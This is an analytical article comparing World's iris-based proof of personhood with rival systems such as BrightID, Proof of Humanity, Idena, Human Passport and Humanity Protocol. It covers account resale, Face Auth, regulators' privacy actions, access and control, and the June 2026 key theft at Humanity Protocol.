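Reports of a trade in World accounts began before its public launch. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite press reports that in 2023 sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites were offering verified accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and they mention an alleged price of $30. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* described the trade as one in iris scans that fraudsters bought to register.

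In April 2026 ZachXBT, a pseudonymous blockchain investigator, reported that websites were charging as little as $0.50 for accounts that had passed World's biometric check, according to Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Are Spiking as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million Users*. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* says he argued that this market has weakened World's original purpose of proving that someone is human.

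These are second-hand reports of asking prices, and they don't show how many accounts were sold or how many still worked. A price of fifty cents could mean that accounts are plentiful, that their owners have already collected the free tokens, or that the seller intends to cheat the buyer. The reports are still plausible, because the cryptography doesn't prevent such sales.

World's main countermeasure is Face Auth, which it piloted in September 2024. The user takes a live selfie, and the app compares it with the Orb's signed face image, which is stored on the user's phone. In October 2026 World made a stricter version generally available to Zoom's business customers. According to Torpey, who cites a World sales presentation, this version compares the Orb's image, a live selfie and frames from the Zoom video, and gives the participant a "Human" badge if all three match.

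Face matching is accurate enough for this job because the software makes only one comparison. At the benchmark rate of one false match in a thousand, a buyer who doesn't particularly resemble the owner would have about a 0.1% chance of passing. A service that requests Face Auth can therefore block most people who bought an account and try to use it themselves.

Face Auth is much weaker if the owner cooperates. If the fund asks for a selfie before it pays out $50, the owner can take the selfie, collect the money and pass most of it to the person who hired them, much as Idena's participants kept returning to solve flips. The attacker has to hire the owner repeatedly instead of buying the identity once, which costs more and is harder to organize, but an attacker will still pay $5 for a share worth $50. Zoom's version is harder to evade because the owner also has to appear on the call. But one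 check keeps the badge active on the Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. Someone else could use the account during that time.

Another defence is to let sellers take their accounts back. If a person can return to an Orb, cancel a sold World ID and get a new one, a careful buyer has less reason to pay for the old one. World had described such reissues in its whitepaper but, as far as Ohlhaver and colleagues knew, had not introduced them by December 2023. They also warn that making accounts hard to sell can push attackers towards renting them. In Idena, paid participation spread after the project did this.

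The other rivals are exposed to the same trade. A Proof of Humanity video, a BrightID evaluation and a Human Passport score all describe the person who enrolled, but anyone with the key or the device can use the account later. Renewals help because the buyer has to find the seller again, although a seller who expects another payment has good reason to come back. Proof of Humanity requires renewal every year, and many of Human Passport's stamps require it about every three months.

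World now also allows one kind of handover. Its AgentKit, introduced in March 2026, lets AI agents act on behalf of verified humans, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*. Rosa could use an agent to buy her one concert ticket. But if she rented her World ID to a ticket dealer, the dealer's agent could present the same kind of proof, and the shop would need other evidence to tell the two purchases apart.

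## Do the rivals' criticisms of World on privacy, access and control hold up?

The rivals say that World collects too much personal data, reaches too few people and leaves too much power with one company. Vitalik Buterin described the same problems in July 2023 in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* and argued that every alternative has problems of its own. He rated three kinds of system:

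| | Social graph, such as BrightID | Biometrics on ordinary phones, such as Proof of Humanity | Biometrics on special hardware, such as World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high |
| Access | Fairly low | High | Medium |
| Decentralization | Fairly high | Fairly high | Fairly low |

Buterin rated World's approach best on privacy and worst on decentralization. These are one person's judgements, and some of the facts behind them have changed. World has since split up its iris codes, as he suggested it could, and it now plans to scale back in most of the countries where it operates.

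### Privacy

BrightID advertises Aura as having "no ID uploads, no biometric scans, no central database to breach". World says it has no central database either. In a January 2026 letter, Tools for Humanity told Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, that it had open-sourced the Orb's hardware design and given users direct control of their biometric data, and that it could now verify people without transferring or storing sensitive personal data. The AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) reproduces the letter.

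World could not have said this at its launch. Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text in a database from 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024. When his essay appeared on the first of those dates, Buterin thought storing the codes was private enough. Someone who scanned your iris could check whether you had joined, and the codes might reveal your sex, ethnicity or some medical conditions, but he pointed out that street cameras capture far more. BayLDA applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organizations to secure personal data regardless of how much street cameras collect.

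World appealed, arguing that the findings "largely pertain to outdated operations", BeInCrypto reported. The regulator's dates support World on storage, because the period covered by its reprimand ends in the month when World split the codes and deleted its old collection. But BayLDA also ordered World to obtain explicit consent for some steps and to provide a proper deletion procedure, and better storage doesn't meet either requirement. It is unclear whether a court has ruled on the appeal.

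Spain has kept World out for longer. The AEPD suspended World's data collection in March 2024 and a court upheld the suspension, according to the law firm Letslaw. The agency complained that World gave people too little information, collected data from minors and did not let users withdraw consent. In February 2026, when the company planned to reopen in Barcelona, the AEPD issued a formal warning. The company postponed the reopening, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026), although the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that World had broken the law, as PPC Land notes.

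The warning concerns World's newer design. The AEPD observed that the Orb turns images of the iris and face into a code that distinguishes one person from everyone else, which appears to be biometric processing even if World then protects the code cryptographically. It doubted that users fully control the data on their phones, since they can reach it only through the company's app. A search for duplicates has to compare each person with everyone else, and the AEPD said that identifying someone among many people tends to need much stronger justification than checking them against their own template.

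The AEPD added that if several methods work equally well, a company must choose the least intrusive, and that it should consider one without biometrics. World would therefore struggle to justify its iris scan if Aura could find duplicates equally well, but the evidence so far does not show that Aura can.

Other authorities have gone further. In autumn 2025, according to Biometric Update, Colombia's competition regulator ordered an "immediate and permanent" closure, the Philippine privacy commission told World to stop processing data, and Thailand suspended iris scans and ordered World to delete biometric data. World said it would appeal in the Philippines. It is unclear how far these orders still apply. Biometric Update also lists Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea among the places where regulators have objected to World. These cases do not show how World compares with its rivals,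 because each authority judged only World.

Aura's promise is accurate, but Aura relies on a map of who knows whom, which can identify people. Suppose Rosa has 20 connections, five of whom have published their BrightID identifiers. Anyone who can see the map can search for accounts connected to all five, and if there is only one, it is Rosa's. In a reply to Buterin, BrightID's founder said he would never claim that BrightID as a whole is anonymous. He added that an authority that seized someone's phone could look at their connections and treat them as guilty by association.

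BrightID does more to keep people's activity private after they are verified. Its nodes use blind signatures, which work like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature reaches the document inside, but the node never sees the document and can't later match it to the person who brought the envelope.

Proof of Humanity exposes much more, because it publishes Rosa's face, voice and wallet address together. Blockchain transactions are public, so anyone who recognizes her can also see what her wallet has received and spent. Buterin noted that the registry can't hide its videos the way World can hide iris codes, because strangers have to watch them to spot fakes. Rosa could use a zero-knowledge proof to stop an app from learning which member she is, but her video would stay online.

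Human Passport says an app can learn that Rosa passed a document check without seeing the document. But her score depends on linking many things to one wallet, perhaps a phone number, a Discord account and years of transactions. Anyone who could read all those links would learn more about her than an iris code reveals. Humanity Protocol needs palm templates, and people can't replace their palms or their irises, so Aura's criticism applies to it as much as to World. Idena requires the least personal information, since users don't provide a name, face, document or list of friends, although its blockchain publicly records each account's rewards.

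BrightID's founder also asked how Rosa could get her identity back if a fake Orb copied her irises, or if a dishonest operator enrolled her and kept the account. World's encryption doesn't address this problem. World could let her scan again and cancel the old account, but then a thief who could fool an Orb with copies of her irises could cancel her new one. The founder asked whether World would need an "iris court" to settle such disputes. In BrightID, people who know Rosa can cancel the stolen account and verify a new one. World's current accounts let users replace their keys, but this doesn't help someone who never held the key.

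### Access

Human Passport objects that a system with a single method fails people when that method is "unavailable in a user's region". This is a fair criticism of the Orb. Buterin doubted that there would ever be an Orb within five kilometres of everyone. Achieving that across all of Kenya would take at least 7,400 Orbs, since each would cover about 79 square kilometres, although far fewer could serve the country's towns. When Buterin wrote, there were a few hundred Orbs worldwide.

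World's current plans make this worse for most people. In June 2026 Tools for Humanity said it would cut back in most of its markets and focus on the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and South Korea, starting with a few cities. It is also adapting the Orb for self-service. Financial firms that use World ID will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees, according to Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*. This will make it easier for a fund manager in New York to prove that they are a unique human, but probably not for a farmer in Kenya. World's selfie and document checks reach more people but are weaker evidence of uniqueness.

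The rivals don't need Orbs, but they have other requirements:

| System | What a newcomer needs | Who is likely to miss out |
|---|---|---|
| World ID, full check | A phone and an Orb within reach | People outside a few cities |
| BrightID | A phone and someone they know in Aura | Newcomers and isolated communities |
| Proof of Humanity | A phone or computer, a deposit and a member's vouch | People with no spare money or no contact |
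| Idena | An invitation and free time at 15:00 UTC | People at work or asleep (it is midnight in Tokyo) |
| Human Passport | Documents or well-used accounts | People with few documents and little online history |
| Humanity Protocol | A palm scan, with a scanner for the veins | People who can't reach a scanner |

Buterin rated Proof of Humanity highest for access because anyone with a smartphone can sign up, but he overlooked the deposit and the vouch that it also requires. He worried that social graphs would exclude whole regions where nobody knew an early member. BrightID's founder agreed that this was its main challenge, though he expected Aura's evaluators to spread around the world without much difficulty.

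Human Passport's range of checks helps people who lack one particular document. It helps the poorest people less, because they often lack several of the things the checks require. Someone without a passport is also unlikely to have years of blockchain transactions, and a phone that can read a passport chip is no use without the passport.

Another complaint about access is that World reaches poor people by paying them. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered World to stop compensating people for iris scans, in cryptocurrency or any other form, according to ANPD's *Voto 19*. ANPD director Miriam Wimmer argued that payment can unduly influence people who accept a scan out of need, BitNotícias reported. Tools for Humanity denied that it paid for scans, but A Gazeta do Amapá found that people who went to its São Paulo sites were clearly motivated by money. The ANPD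 upheld the ban in August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order*.

For its planned return to Spain, World proposed replacing tokens with digital subscriptions and benefits from local services. These might attract fewer people who urgently need cash, but Brazil's ban would cover these rewards too. Buterin saw a benefit in paying people regularly, because it would give anyone who had sold their World ID a reason to cancel the sale, though they would need to get to an Orb to do so.

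The rivals' systems also involve money. Kleros has offered tokens to people who register with Proof of Humanity, and Idena rewards people for taking part in each ceremony. BrightID's founder said people had sold their BrightID accounts because they didn't know what the accounts were. The complaint is still stronger against World, because its users give up something they can't change. Someone who regrets an Idena ceremony has lost half an hour, and someone who sold a BrightID account can ask people who know them to verify a new one.

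### Control

Human Passport objects more broadly that a single-method system "fails completely". World's method depends on the Orb, and Buterin warned that a dishonest or hacked Orb maker could invent any number of iris codes and get a World ID for each. In 2023 Tools for Humanity was the only maker. It planned to let other companies make Orbs, have a member-run organization approve them, and hold regular audits, which Buterin compared to nuclear inspections. He also wanted users to be able to prove which Orb had issued their ID, so that apps could reject IDs from a bad Orb.

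World has since released the Orb's hardware design, and its product chief, Tiago Sada, says everything is "open source and auditable", as Nusca reports. Engineers can study the design, but they can't tell from it whether the Orb in a particular shop matches. Adding manufacturers would make World less dependent on one company, but it would also give attackers more targets, and they might need to compromise only one.

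*The Orb's Eye* (Annett, Keagle and Giordano, 2025), an essay from the US National Defense University, calls World a global point of failure because Tools for Humanity keeps control of the data. World splits the iris codes, which weakens that argument but doesn't address the essay's concern about compromised Orbs. The essay proposes that national or intergovernmental bodies oversee the Orbs. Buterin was more worried about governments, which could ban Orbs or secretly enrol travellers at border control and keep their accounts.

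Tools for Humanity also largely controls the rules. The Worldcoin Foundation remains the steward of the World ID protocol, but it was Tools for Humanity that decided in June to charge apps and withdraw from markets. Since October 2025, the company's German subsidiary alone has been responsible for the Orb data of users in Spain.

Human Passport depends less on any one check, but it still depends on whoever calculates the score. Its January update, for example, retired the BrightID and Idena stamps and changed the value of others. A project can choose a custom scoring system, but an attacker who took over the standard one could give any wallet a passing score, however many checks that score was supposed to combine.

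BrightID says that no single party controls who counts as verified in Aura. But Aura's managers can cut off whole regions of the graph when they suspect an attack, and there may be few managers. The founder imagined 10 billion users, with 1% taking part in Aura and 1% of those acting as managers, which would give a million managers. With 100,000 users, the same proportions would give ten. In BrightID's earlier system, existing hosts voted on new ones, but the founder admitted that this was cumbersome and never grew.

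In Proof of Humanity, whoever controlled a majority of the staked PNK could decide disputes. In Idena, who held the accounts' keys mattered more than the formal rules. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that 23 entities controlled about 40% of Idena accounts.

### Seven keys on one computer

Humanity Protocol lost control of its token in June 2026 because one computer held seven of its private keys. Six of them belonged to multisignature wallets, which need several keys to approve a transaction, so a thief can't use one key alone. Any three of the six keys to the project's Ethereum wallet could approve a transaction. If six people hold one key each and each independently has a 5% chance of being hacked, a thief has about a 0.2% chance of getting three keys. If three of the keys are on one computer with the same 5% risk, the chance is at least 5%.

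According to the project's incident report, as described in The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine*, the keys accidentally ended up in a backup on a developer's machine around June 2025, when the network launched. One key was for an ordinary Ethereum wallet, three were for the multisignature wallet on Ethereum, and three were for another multisignature wallet on BNB Smart Chain, a second blockchain that carried the token.

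On 8 June the attacker took about 6 million H tokens from the ordinary wallet. They then used the three Ethereum keys to take over the bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains, replace its software and drain another 141 million. They used the other three keys to create 300 million new tokens on BNB Smart Chain. In total, the attacker stole or created about 447 million tokens, causing estimated losses of $36 million. Every transaction carried valid signatures, so the blockchains processed them as the owner's. Rekt's *Humanity Protocol* notes that there was no timelock, a compulsory delay before a change takes effect. A timelock would have given the team a chance to respond.

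The project hired the security firm Quantstamp, whose *Investigation Summary* (2026) explains the break-in. On 5 June, a director of the company that issues the token opened an attachment to an email that appeared to come from Bithumb, a Korean crypto exchange. The attacker then installed malware that gave them remote control of the director's Windows computer. Neither of its two antivirus programs detected the malware. Quantstamp also found that the attacker had emptied about 150 wallets that the project used for its operations.

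Its figures are lower than the project's, at about 100 million new tokens and more than $21 million in proceeds, but it was still tracing the money from BNB Smart Chain. The token's price on open exchanges fell by about 89%. Humanity Protocol suspended the bridge and offered $1 million for information leading to the recovery of the stolen assets.

Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol key storage error, malware infection lead to massive token breach* reports no indication that the palm biometrics had failed, and neither the incident report nor Quantstamp's summary describes a theft of palm data. The token theft still bears on Human Passport's argument, because the attacker didn't need to defeat the biometrics. In any system where a few keys can replace the software that runs the register of people, a thief with those keys could add invented people as easily as this one added tokens.

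### New products and a disputed comparison

Humanity Protocol announced that it would focus less on telling people from bots and more on verifying users' identities and personal attributes. World is moving in a similar direction as it looks for paying customers. In June 2026, after layoffs in its team of about 500, Tools for Humanity said it would charge apps for verification and keep World ID free for users. Its new plan doesn't mention the basic income that the founders once promoted.

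In October, World launched banking tools that combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are among the financial firms adopting its technology. World's Zoom badge also signals that participants are who they claim to be. That helps a company worried about a deepfake of its finance director, but identifying someone goes beyond proof of personhood.

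Human Passport now offers sanctions screening and a credential called Proof of Clean Hands. Someone has to identify Rosa to check her against a sanctions list, even if the app requesting the check receives only a zero-knowledge proof of the result.

Its owner, Holonym, has also claimed to be much larger than World. When Holonym's purchase of Gitcoin Passport became public in 2025, TechRound reported that the combined project would surpass World's identity proofs "by a factor of 3x". The claim relied on Holonym's 34.5 million zero-knowledge credentials. One person can hold several credentials, so if each person held five, there would be 6.9 million holders.

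The claim implies that World had about 11.5 million people, while Gitcoin Passport had 2.1 million users, less than a fifth as many. By mid-2026 the gap had widened, with 17.9 million people on World and 2.18 million Human Passport accounts. Some figures for World are no more reliable. Biometric Update wrote in June that 450 million people had signed up for World ID, but in January it had counted just over 17 million verified people and nearly 40 million app users.
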